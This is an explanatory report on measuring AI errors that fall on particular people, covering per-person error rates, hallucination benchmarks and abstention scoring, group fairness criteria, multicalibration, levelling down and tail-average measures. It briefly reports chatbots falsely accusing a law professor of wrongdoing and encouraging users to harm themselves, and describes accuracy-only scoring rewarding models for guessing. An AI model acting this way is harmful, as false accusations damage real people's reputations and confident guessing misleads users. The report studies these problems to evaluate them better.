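# Measuring AI errors that fall heavily on particular people

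## Why an average error rate can hide serious harm to a few people

The average error rate of an AI system is the share of all tested claims or answers that are wrong, whoever they concern. Companies and researchers use it to compare systems and to track progress between versions. It does not show whether the errors are spread evenly or concentrated on a few people, or whether a typical error is a wrong date or a false report of a crime. Other measurements address those questions, including comparisons between groups and audits that count errors person by person.

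Suppose two systems each make 20 claims about each of 1,000 people, and each gets 200 of its 20,000 claims wrong. System A gets a single date wrong for each of 200 people. System B gets all 20 claims wrong for each of 10 people, including a claim that the person is a criminal, and makes no errors about the other 990.

| Measure | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average error rate | 200 / 20,000 = 1% | 200 / 20,000 = 1% |
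| Share of people with any error | 200 / 1,000 = 20% | 10 / 1,000 = 1% |
| Error rate for the worst-described person | 1 / 20 = 5% | 20 / 20 = 100% |

The two systems have the same average error rate, and B does twenty times better on the share of people with any error. Only the last row, which uses the per-person error rate (the share of claims about one person that are wrong), gives any sign of the ten people B has called criminals. Even that row ignores how serious each error is. If each of A's wrong dates were instead a false accusation of theft, A's column would stay the same, even though 200 people would have a serious grievance.

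### Some terms

Most of the systems at issue are large language models, which generate text by predicting which words come next. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains that a fluent, confident answer can still be wrong because the model produces a plausible continuation and does not look up a verified fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements that language models generate. But Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, also count incoherent and unverified statements if the text presents them without qualification, so two teams could count different numbers of hallucinations in the same answer.

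A model abstains when it declines to answer or replies that it does not know. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. A system card is a report a company publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards, such as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A severe error is a false statement or decision that could seriously damage someone's reputation, liberty, health or livelihood.

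### Who gets hurt

An error can hurt the person it describes or the person who receives it. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) gives examples of both. ChatGPT 3.5 falsely stated that Lemley, a law professor, was liable for misappropriating trade secrets. Other chatbots have encouraged users to harm themselves. Norman and colleagues describe other recipients, such as voters who could miss early voting because a model gave them the wrong date.

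Wrong decisions can also harm particular people. A hiring algorithm can reject a good applicant, and police face recognition can match an innocent person to a suspect's photograph. A yes/no decision is easier to evaluate than a paragraph of prose because it can go wrong in only two ways, as a false positive or a false negative. Accuracy counts both errors the same, although *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) points out that they can have different implications. Accuracy also averages across people, and *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness in Law Enforcement* (2026) warns that equal overall accuracy can conceal unequal error rates between demographic groups. The rest of this report mainly covers false statements about people, and it includes decisions and advice where researchers have developed the methods further.

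### Why errors bunch

System B is an extreme case, but there are reasons to expect errors to concentrate on some people. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, analysed arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that no pattern predicts. In their stylised setting, a model that has had only its initial training on text hallucinates on at least roughly the share of these facts that appear exactly once in that text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A private person's birthday is more likely to be among those that appear once, perhaps in an obituary, than that of someone as famous as Einstein, which appears many times.

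So errors should fall disproportionately on people who have rarely been written about. The theorem applies to a model before the later training that companies use to reduce hallucination, and it covers how errors are distributed, not how serious they are. Lemley had written academic articles about trade secrets, and to explain the severity of the error in his case, Henderson and colleagues guess that the model may have turned an association between his name and that topic into an accusation.

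The problem is well documented in medical imaging. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes how high overall accuracy can hide a model's consistent failure to detect a rare but aggressive type of cancer. There is less evidence on defamation. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports how the developers of an open model tested it for invented lawsuits and false biographies of private people. The results varied widely with the language and the name. The model refused in the vast majority of cases, which is mildly reassuring about this model, but an average would hide the differences between names.

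### Four choices behind an error rate

Anyone who publishes an error rate has decided what to count as one item, how to weigh a serious error against a trivial one, whether an error matters more when more people see it, and how to treat cases where the model declines to answer.

How much progress a company appears to have made can depend on whether errors are counted per claim or per answer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that, on prompts where users had flagged factual errors, GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but its full answers were only 18% less likely to contain any error. In an older OpenAI chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, the ranking of two models depends on the measure. OpenAI o3 had a slightly lower rate of wrong claims than GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%), but a higher rate of answers with at least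 one major wrong claim (22.0% against 20.6%). Both gaps are small, and the second measure also differs in counting only major errors.

o3's errors may also have clustered in a minority of answers. The model averaged 7.7 correct claims per answer, which implies about 8.8 claims in total, 1.1 of them wrong. If errors were independent, about 70% of answers would contain at least one, but only 22% contained a major error. Either the errors did cluster or most of them were minor, and the chart doesn't show which.

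An error rate per claim or per answer can hide errors concentrated on a few people. The GPT-6 Astra card reports how many answers contain any error and how often the model repeats the particular error a user flagged. To get a per-person rate, an evaluator has to group the claims by the person they describe before calculating it.

Severity is harder to measure because someone has to judge it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) count a long answer with one or more falsehoods as a single error, and acknowledge that their framework does not separate errors by magnitude. Under that rule, a biography with a wrong graduation year scores the same as one with an invented criminal conviction. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), a medical test of how well models read Indian outpatient prescriptions, sorts errors into three severity tiers. Invented medicines are in the top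 tier because they can directly harm a patient, and invented clinical values are lower. It reports counts for each tier instead of one blended rate, partly because readers can't tell from a rate alone whether there were a few events or many.

*Beyond Truth Discovery* (2026) splits the severity of false claims during disasters into how believable a claim is and how harmful it would be if people believed it. This split also works well for claims about people. Nobody would believe that a dentist is three hundred years old, but a claim that she defrauded her patients, backed by a made-up newspaper article, is both believable and ruinous. Henderson and colleagues note that language models' false accusations come with invented quotations from reputable sources. Believability also depends on the reader. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points out that a hedged falsehood that a user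 discounts can get the same label as a confident one that the user acts on.

The weights an evaluator picks can decide which method scores best. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a paper on methods for tracing the source of failures, keeps every prediction fixed and recomputes the scores under different weights. When each of two methods does better on a different group of records, some choice of weights reverses their ranking.

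A benchmark usually gives each question equal weight, but users ask some questions more often than others. In the system card *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, OpenAI reports safety results on prompts built around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. To estimate the error rate in ordinary use, an evaluator would have to weight each error by how often users run into it. But this weighting can hide harm to private individuals. Hardly anyone asks about them, so errors about them barely change the rate, even though the one person who does ask may be a prospective employer. *Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (2026) makes a related argument about content moderation, where mistakes about the few accounts that link separate communities do outsized damage that averages over all accounts miss.

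Abstention has the best-documented effect. SimpleQA is a benchmark of short factual questions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, a prompted ChatGPT classifier grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI published the results in the first three rows below for two of its models, and the remaining rows are calculated from them.

| SimpleQA result | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
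| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |
| Correct minus wrong | −2 × 2 = −4 points | −51 points |

o4-mini scores slightly higher than the other model on accuracy, the usual headline figure, but does worse on every row that counts wrong answers. Its net score in the last row is 47 points lower (24 − 75 = −51, against 22 − 26 = −4).

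The second-to-last row is called the hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a current benchmark of factual recall. The most accurate model on the benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of questions correctly and has a net score of 67, which implies that it answers about 12% incorrectly, more than half of the 21% it does not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. A small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third lowest, at 8%, so a low rate does not require wide knowledge.

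An abstention doesn't harm a person the chatbot was asked to describe, so the relevant error rate for that person is wrong answers as a share of all questions asked. But a patient who needs advice may lose something when the model doesn't answer. Evaluators can account for these stakes by giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for an error. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p)L, which is positive only if p exceeds L/(1 + L). Answering is therefore worthwhile above 50% confidence when L is 1, and above 90% when L is 9. An evaluator who thought a false accusation did 99 times as much harm as a correct answer did good would want the model to abstain below 99% confidence.

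The penalty for errors also affects which safeguards look worth adopting. Kalai and colleagues had models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.61, but its score with a one-point penalty for each error rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

### The case for averages

Averages are popular for good reasons, including their stability. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found a correlation of 0.991 between net scores on its public and private questions, with a mean difference of 0.2 points. Counts of rare disasters vary far more from sample to sample. An evaluator who checked 50 of System B's 1,000 people at random would have about a 60% chance of missing all ten victims and reporting no errors.

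Average error rates are also easier to measure than harm. An automatic grader can mark thousands of short answers, but a person has to judge whether a sentence would lose someone their job, and people would probably disagree. Kalai and colleagues consider penalties that reflect likely real-world harm ideal but impractical, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. But the averages are somewhat imprecise. OpenAI puts the inherent error rate of the SimpleQA dataset at about 3%. That hardly matters when one model is wrong 26% of the time and another 75%, but it is three times the error rate in the two-system example.

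The strongest argument for averages is that they track total harm. If every error does about the same damage, total harm is the number of claims times the error rate times the damage per error, so halving the average error rate halves the harm, whoever bears it. A defender of averages can extend this to unequal errors by weighting them. If a false accusation counts as 100 and any other error as 1, and exactly one of the 20 false claims about each of System B's victims is an accusation, then System A scores 200 and System B scores 1,190, so the weighted average distinguishes the two systems.

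The total still doesn't reflect how concentrated the errors are. A System C that made the same ten accusations, got everything else about those ten people right, and spread 190 wrong dates over 190 other people would also score 1,190. Whether B or C is worse depends on how errors about one person combine. B's victims have no true details to set against the accusation, but a reader who recognises nineteen true details in C's account may be readier to believe the twentieth. An evaluator who wants to know how the worst-affected people fare needs a different formula, such as the tail average, which is the mean loss among the worst-affected fraction.

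## What fairness theory measures when it compares groups

Most fairness theory in machine learning compares groups. A researcher picks an attribute such as race or sex, computes the same statistic for each group, and treats a large gap as a warning. This method, called disaggregated evaluation, is the usual way to find differences that an average hides. Researchers developed the theory around yes/no decisions, such as whether to grant bail or a loan, but much of it also applies to false statements about people.

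### The group measures

Suppose a court uses a tool that flags some defendants as likely to reoffend, and later finds out which defendants did. The table gives made-up results for two groups of 100 people. The base rate is the share of a group who reoffended.

| | Formula | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, reoffended | TP | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | FP | 10 | 4 |
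| Not flagged, reoffended | FN | 10 | 16 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | TN | 40 | 64 |
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / all | 50% | 32% |
| Average error rate | (FP + FN) / all | 20% | 20% |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / all | 50% | 20% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 6% |
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | 20% | 50% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | TP / (TP + FP) | 80% | 80% |
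| Share of unflagged people who reoffended | FN / (FN + TN) | 20% | 20% |

Each fairness criterion requires some of these rows to match. Statistical parity requires equal selection rates. Error rate balance requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Predictive parity requires that flagged people reoffend at the same rate in both groups. Calibration within groups requires every score to match the reoffense rate among the people in each group who get it, so about 80% of those who score 0.8 should reoffend. If this tool's two labels stand for risks of 80% and 20%, it is perfectly calibrated for both groups.

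The average error rates match too. But among people who do not reoffend, the tool flags 20% of those in Group 1 and only 6% of those in Group 2. It also misses half of Group 2's reoffenders.

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) choose fairness criteria according to the harm a mistake does. In cancer screening most of the harm comes from missed cases, so the false negative rate matters most. When police software mistakes a passer-by for a suspect, the harm comes from a false positive. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, says statistical parity suits hiring and university admissions but is hard to justify for predicting crime.

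The choice of denominator also matters. Mittelstadt and colleagues distinguish the share of people in jail who are innocent from the share of innocent people who are in jail. The same distinction applies to chatbots. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people have criminal convictions, and a model correctly identifies 90 of them but invents convictions for 10 of the other 9,900 people. One in ten of the convictions it reports is false, and an employer reading such a report would want to know that figure. The false positive rate is 10 in 9,900, or about 0.1%, and is the closest of these measures to a private person's risk of defamation.

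### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

The conflict became a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the tool's maker, replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova analysed the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that both were right. The tool was approximately calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at the usual cut-offs, but its error rates differed widely between the two groups.

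An identity connects these quantities. Write p for a group's base rate, PPV for the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FPR and FNR for the two error rates. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

This follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN reoffend and the tool correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. Each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect ones on average. Dividing the number of incorrect flags by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate. For Group 2 in the table, the rate is 0.32/0.68 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.5, or about 6%.

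If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) but different base rates, at least one of their error rates must differ. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With equal PPV and equal false negative rates, that difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. COMPAS also had a lower false negative rate for black defendants, which widens the gap in false positive rates.

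Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a risk tool can meet three fairness conditions at once only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and that the same is true of people who don't reoffend. A tool that approximately meets all three must be close to one of those two cases. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, including scoring by a panel of human judges.

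The theorem leaves open which criterion to give up. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, defend calibration with an example about rain forecasts. A year in advance, a forecaster gives each of ten days an 80% chance of rain in city A and a 20% chance in city B. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two in B. The forecasts could hardly be better, yet the forecaster gave A's sunny days four times the chance of rain that B's got, so error rate balance fails. Nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny, so the imbalance doesn't show that the forecaster was careless.

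I don't think the analogy settles the matter for defendants.

Unlike a weather forecast, a risk score affects the person it is about. A defendant who would not have reoffended may stay in jail because of how similar people behaved. The base rates are also open to doubt, because recidivism in this literature usually means a new arrest. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a perfectly calibrated score reproduces that difference.

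A gap in error rates between groups is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove unfairness. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show that even the best possible model generally performs differently across groups when the groups' circumstances differ. They recommend stating causal assumptions about where the differences come from and reweighting the data to control for them. They also warn that the comparison may be invalid if the data systematically under-represent some people.

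False statements about the past are an easier case than predictions. A court record shows whether a dentist has a conviction, so perfect prediction, one of the two exceptions to the theorem, is possible in principle. A model without access to the record can also decline to answer. A company whose chatbot falsely accuses people in one group more often than people in another therefore has a weaker excuse than the maker of a risk score.

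### How groups hide people

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that accepts every black man and every white woman, and nobody else. If the population divides evenly by race and sex, the classifier accepts 50% of men, 50% of women, 50% of black people and 50% of white people. An auditor who checks race and sex separately finds nothing wrong, even though the classifier rejects every black woman and every white man.

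The obvious remedy is to check the intersections, as the Gender Shades audit of commercial face-analysis software did for skin type and sex, but the number of intersections grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and twenty produce more than a million. An auditor who spreads 10,000 test cases evenly over 1,024 combinations has fewer than ten cases in each, so one mistake changes a group's error rate by more than ten percentage points.

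Kearns and colleagues search for the worst subgroup instead of listing them all. Their auditor is a learning algorithm that looks for a rule, based on the protected attributes, for picking out people the classifier treats differently. They prove that this search is computationally hard in the worst case, even for simple rules, though standard learning methods often work on real data. To repair a classifier, they set up a game in which a learner proposes classifiers and the auditor returns the subgroup that fares worst each time. On a communities and crime dataset with 18 protected attributes, this produced classifiers with approximately equal false positive rates across a very large family of subgroups, but they still had non-trivial error.

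Ordinary fairness methods do not reliably ensure fairness for groups defined by more than one attribute. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes experiments in which common methods often satisfied fairness constraints for each attribute alone but substantially violated them for intersections of attributes.

No audit can protect every possible subgroup because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it gets wrong. The ten people whom System B called criminals in the previous section's example are such a group. A subgroup audit would find them only if they shared an attribute that the auditor had recorded. For chatbots, useful attributes might include how little has been published about a person, or whether they share a name with someone notorious. Neither is a legally protected characteristic, but the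 mathematics works for any attribute.

### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration, which extends calibration to a large family of overlapping groups. They illustrate the need for it with a group in which half the members are certain to have some outcome and the other half are certain not to. A predictor that gives everyone in the group a 50% chance is calibrated for the group as a whole, since half of them do have the outcome. But it is useless to every member, and arguably discriminatory if the data were enough to distinguish the two halves.

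Multicalibration is defined for a family C of groups, such as all those defined by the values of four recorded attributes. With 100 yes-or-no attributes, there are about 63 million such groups. A predictor is α-calibrated on a group if, after setting aside at most a fraction α of the members, the remaining members who receive any given prediction v have an average true probability within α of v. It is α-multicalibrated if it is α-calibrated on every group in C.

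The algorithm repeatedly looks for a miscalibrated group and corrects it:

1. Give everyone a prediction of 0.5.
2. Take a group in C and, within it, the people whose current predictions fall in the same narrow band. Skip the band if it contains too few people.
3. Compare their average prediction with an estimate of how often the outcome actually occurs among people like them.
4. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, shift all of those people's predictions by the difference, keeping them between 0 and 1.
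5. Go through the groups and bands again until none needs correcting, then give everyone in a band the band's average prediction.

Suppose that, for the group with two halves, C contains the whole group and the half certain to have the outcome. The whole group passes at first because 0.5 is right on average. The half certain to have the outcome fails, so the algorithm raises its predictions to 1. On the next pass, the only members of the whole group still at 0.5 are the people who will not have the outcome, so the algorithm lowers their predictions to 0. The predictions are now perfect, although C does not include the second half as a separate group.

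The process has to stop because every correction reduces the sum of squared differences between the predictions and the true probabilities by at least a fixed amount, and that sum starts out finite and can't go below zero. The amount of data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so it stays manageable even for very large families of groups. Running time is the harder constraint because it grows in proportion to the number of groups unless the family has a structure that a learning algorithm can use.

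Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that multicalibration need not reduce accuracy much. For any set of existing predictors, some multicalibrated predictor has a mean squared error less than 6α above that of the best one. This bound is fairly loose, since at α = 0.01 it allows an increase of 0.06, while predicting 0.5 for everyone gives an error of at most 0.25. But they also show that when multicalibration changes an existing model's predictions a lot, the model becomes more accurate.

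Industry has been slow to adopt multicalibration. *MCGrad* (2025) reports that a multicalibration algorithm used in production deployments improved both calibration and performance measures that tend to track business results. One lesson was that engineers often don't know which groups to worry about, so they are unlikely to adopt a tool that makes them list the groups by hand.

The same idea could be applied to a chatbot's confidence. Among the claims that the model rates 90% likely to be true, about 90% of those about nurses should be true, and the same should hold for claims about Kenyans and about people with almost no online presence. This would still not protect every individual. The definition exempts up to a fraction α of each group, so at α = 0.01 the predictions for 100 people in a group of 10,000 could be arbitrarily bad. It also covers only groups above a minimum size. And if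 the data are biased, or too limited to distinguish people within a group, calibrating to them achieves little.

### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from individuals. Their rule is that a system should treat similar people similarly, which they write as

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here d(x, y) is the distance between people x and y for the task, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. M(x) gives the probability of each outcome for x, and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For a loan, D can be the difference between two people's chances of approval. If two applicants are at distance 0.1 and one has a 60% chance of a loan, the other's chance must be between 50% and 70%. The lender then chooses the most profitable policy that satisfies this condition for every pair of applicants.

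Individual fairness blocks some abuses that statistical parity permits. An employer could interview enough minority candidates to satisfy parity but deliberately pick weak ones, then cite their poor performance to justify discrimination. Individual fairness would require the employer to give strong minority candidates roughly the same chance of an interview as equally strong majority candidates.

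But someone has to choose the distance measure d. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) objects that similarity has to be defined anew for each context, and that the rule compares only people who are similar. The constraint does weaken as distance grows, and it disappears at distance 1, so the lender may treat two applicants as differently as it likes if whoever chose d placed them that far apart.

Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that justifying the measure is among the hardest parts of their approach. They argue that organisations already use such measures, such as credit scores, and should publish them so others can criticise them. A regulator could impose a measure, or a civil rights organisation could propose one. They also suggest asking a panel of experts about selected pairs and inferring the rest.

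Later work has developed this last suggestion. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, learn the measure from answers to questions like "is person i more similar to person j or to person k?", which are easier to answer than questions that ask for a number. They prove that their algorithm converges quickly to the true measure, and in their experiments, models that were fair under the learned measure were similarly fair under the true one. *FairExpand* (2025) deals with data in which similarity is known for only some pairs. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) tests candidate measures for recidivism tools. Crowdworkers see two defendants whom a measure rates as very similar but whose risk scores are far apart, and judge whether the difference in scores is fair.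 If they often find it fair, the measure has probably left out something relevant.

These methods make a measure easier to obtain, but they don't settle whose judgement it should reflect. A proof that a method converges to the true measure assumes that one exists, and people who disagree about whether a past arrest makes two defendants different may not share a single measure.

The similarity measure is less of a problem for false statements of fact. Two people with no criminal record are identical with respect to the claim "has a criminal record", so a model should be equally likely to make that claim about each of them. But a model also satisfies this rule if it falsely accuses both of them equally often.

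### Levelling down

When a fairness measure records only the difference between groups, an organisation can improve its result by serving the better-off group worse. Mittelstadt and colleagues call this levelling down and illustrate it with lung cancer screening. Suppose a system catches 90% of future cancers among white patients and 70% among Black patients. Its developers flag more of the uncertain cases among Black patients, which raises the rate for that group to 80% but leads to some unnecessary scans. They decide that going further would reduce accuracy too much. They can still equalise the rates by relabelling some high-risk white patients as low-risk until the rate for white patients also falls to 80%. The system then misses ten more of every 100 white patients who will develop cancer, and no Black patient benefits.

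A fairness constraint can make some people worse off without anyone intending it. Developers usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies the constraint. Changing the decisions the model is least sure of reduces accuracy the least, and both groups contain such cases. The most accurate way to equalize the groups is therefore often to decide uncertain cases more favorably in one group and less favorably in the other. If a report gives only the remaining gap between the groups, readers can't tell who was made worse off.

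Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Both reduced the gap between groups by improving results for the disadvantaged group and worsening them for the advantaged one. They concede that this alone doesn't show the losses were avoidable. They also cite a more troubling study by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods in computer vision improved equality but lowered the average share of true cases found in every group. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) likewise found, on employment data, that penalising gaps led to inefficient models, meaning that another model could have done better for at least one group without doing worse for any.

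*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulated advertising and found that requiring parity in who saw high-stakes ads, such as job ads, could leave men worse off and women no better off. Requiring the platform to show as many of these ads as before prevented this and moved the cost to the platform. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) used real ads to examine a system that Meta introduced under a legal settlement. The system reduced disparities on the settlement's metrics but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities.

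Strict egalitarians, who value equality for its own sake, can accept levelling down, though few philosophers hold that view without also valuing welfare. Levelling down can also be a tactic. Benton County in Oregon suspended all marriage licences while the courts considered same-sex marriage, and campaigners took this as support. But when the city of Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools to avoid desegregating them, equal treatment helped nobody. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that machine learning rarely meets the conditions that would justify levelling down, especially in medicine, where finding one patient's cancer takes nothing from another. They accept using gaps between groups to diagnose problems, but object to making the gap itself the target.

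Statistical parity, error rate balance, predictive parity and individual fairness are all open to the objection. Calibration partly avoids it, because it compares predictions with outcomes, so making one group's scores less accurate doesn't improve another group's calibration. But a calibrated predictor can still be nearly useless, for example if it gives every member of a group the group's average outcome. Multicalibration limits this problem by requiring the predictor to distinguish between subgroups in a specified family.

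Minimum standards avoid the objection more fully. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, under which every group must reach a set level, such as 85% of cancers found. Making the better-off group worse off brings nobody closer to that level. Nor does it reduce worst-group error, the error rate of the group that a system serves worst. When they applied a minimum selection rate to a standard income dataset, the disadvantaged group's rate rose until it matched the other group's, and then both rose together. This result comes from the data used to fit the model, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't establish how well it would work on new people. The minimum rate also reduced accuracy more than ordinary parity did at the same level of equality. In cancer screening, that means more false alarms, and a hospital would have to pay for the extra scans.

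For false accusations, the equivalent would be a maximum rate for every group, such as one false accusation per 1,000 claims. A company couldn't meet this limit by accusing more people in other groups. It could have the model refuse to discuss private individuals, which would deprive users of some true information but defame nobody. However, the limit would apply to a group's average, so in a group of 1,000 people with 20 claims about each, it would allow 20 false accusations, all of which could be about the same person.

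## Formulas that give weight to the worst-off people

A maximum error rate for every group is a limit on worst-group error. To compute worst-group error, an evaluator gives each claim or decision a loss, such as 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, averages the losses within each group, and takes the highest average:

worst-group error = max over groups g of E[loss | group g].

The result depends on which groups the evaluator lists. The tail average needs no list.

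### The tail average

The tail average, the mean loss among the worst-affected fraction α of people, comes from finance, where its name is conditional value at risk (CVaR). Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, made it practical to compute and pointed out that the method also works outside finance. Their formula is

CVaR_α = min over η of { η + (1/α) × E[(L − η)₊] }.

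Here L is the loss of a randomly chosen person, η is a threshold, and (L − η)₊ is the amount by which L exceeds the threshold, or zero if it doesn't.

This calculation uses the worst 10% of people in the two-system example, with each person's error rate as the loss. For System B, η = 0 gives 0 + 10 × 1% = 10%, and any higher threshold gives a larger result, so the minimum is 10%. For System A, η = 0 also gives 10%, but η = 5% gives the minimum, 5% + 0 = 5%.

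| Worst-affected fraction | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 5% | 100% |
| 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 20% | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 2% | 2% |
| 100% | 1% | 1% |

The comparison depends on what fraction of people is counted as worst-off. System A does better at every fraction below 20%, and the two systems tie at 20% and above. An evaluator who published only the figure for the worst 25% would report no difference between them.

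A percentile would mislead even more. The person at the 90th percentile has an error rate of 5% under System A and zero under System B, so B looks better. The tail average avoids this because it takes into account how high error rates are beyond the threshold. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) emphasises this advantage. It also covers awkward cases that arise in finite samples, such as when the tail is the worst 0.25% of 1,000 people, which is 2.5 people.

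The tail average reflects severity only if the losses are weighted by severity. With the earlier weights of 100 for a false accusation and 1 for any other error, each of System B's ten victims would have a loss of 119 from one false accusation and 19 minor errors. If all 200 of System A's errors were false accusations, the average loss among the worst-off 1% would be 100 under A and 119 under B. Among the worst-off 10%, it would be 100 under A and 11.9 under B, so A would score better than B at 1% but worse at 10%.

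### Why nobody has to list the groups

The tail average equals the highest mean loss of any group that makes up a fraction α of the population. For any such group and any threshold η, the group's mean loss is at most η plus the average amount by which its members' losses exceed η. That average excess is at most 1/α times the average excess in the whole population, a limit reached when everyone above the threshold belongs to the group. So the expression in braces is never lower than the group's mean loss. The two are equal when the group consists of the worst-affected people and η is the lowest loss among them.

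If the tail average at 5% is an error rate of 8%, then no group that makes up at least 5% of the population has an error rate above 8%, even if nobody has thought of that group. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) also runs the calculation in reverse. It fixes the highest acceptable loss and looks for the smallest fraction at which the tail average stays within that limit. With a limit of 5%, System A passes at every fraction, while System B passes only at fractions of 20% or more. This method requires choosing the limit instead of α.

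The tail average also escapes the levelling-down objection, because raising anyone's loss can never lower it. Measures that add a penalty for inequality don't always have this property. Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, start from the average loss of each group and minimise the mean of those losses plus λ times their deviation. For two groups of equal size, with the standard deviation as the measure, this is

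(L₁ + L₂)/2 + (λ/2) × |L₁ − L₂|.

At λ = 1, the expression equals the larger of the two losses, which is the worst-group error. Above 1, it rewards levelling down. At λ = 2, for example, losses of 10% and 30% score 40%, while losses of 30% and 30% score 30%. Williamson and Menon also connect their approach to the risk measures used in finance, and propose minimising the CVaR of the group losses as a special case. That version works for any number of groups and does not reward this kind of levelling down.

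Tail averages can also reduce the amount of data needed to test for differences between many groups. In *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023) study the largest gap between any group's performance and the average. They prove that a reliable test for this gap, using random samples, needs a sample at least proportional to the number of groups. If the auditor tests a tail average of the gaps instead, the sample has to grow only with the square root of that number. Twenty yes-or-no attributes, for example, produce 1,048,576 groups, and the square root of that is 1,024. However, the tail-average test tolerates large gaps in a small share of groups. Because it still measures gaps, a system can also pass it by levelling down.

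### Training for the worst group

Developers can also minimise these quantities when they train a model. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) minimised worst-group loss on three datasets with misleading patterns. In Waterbirds, a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, it has to identify hair colour, and blond men are the rarest group. In MultiNLI, it has to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words like "never" usually signal a contradiction, so a model that relies on them fails on the exceptions.

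Their algorithm keeps a weight for each group. Whenever the model does badly on an example, the algorithm raises the weight of that example's group, so later examples from the group have more influence on the model. The table gives test accuracy, first on average and then for the worst group.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Rare groups weighted up in advance | Training for the worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
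| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
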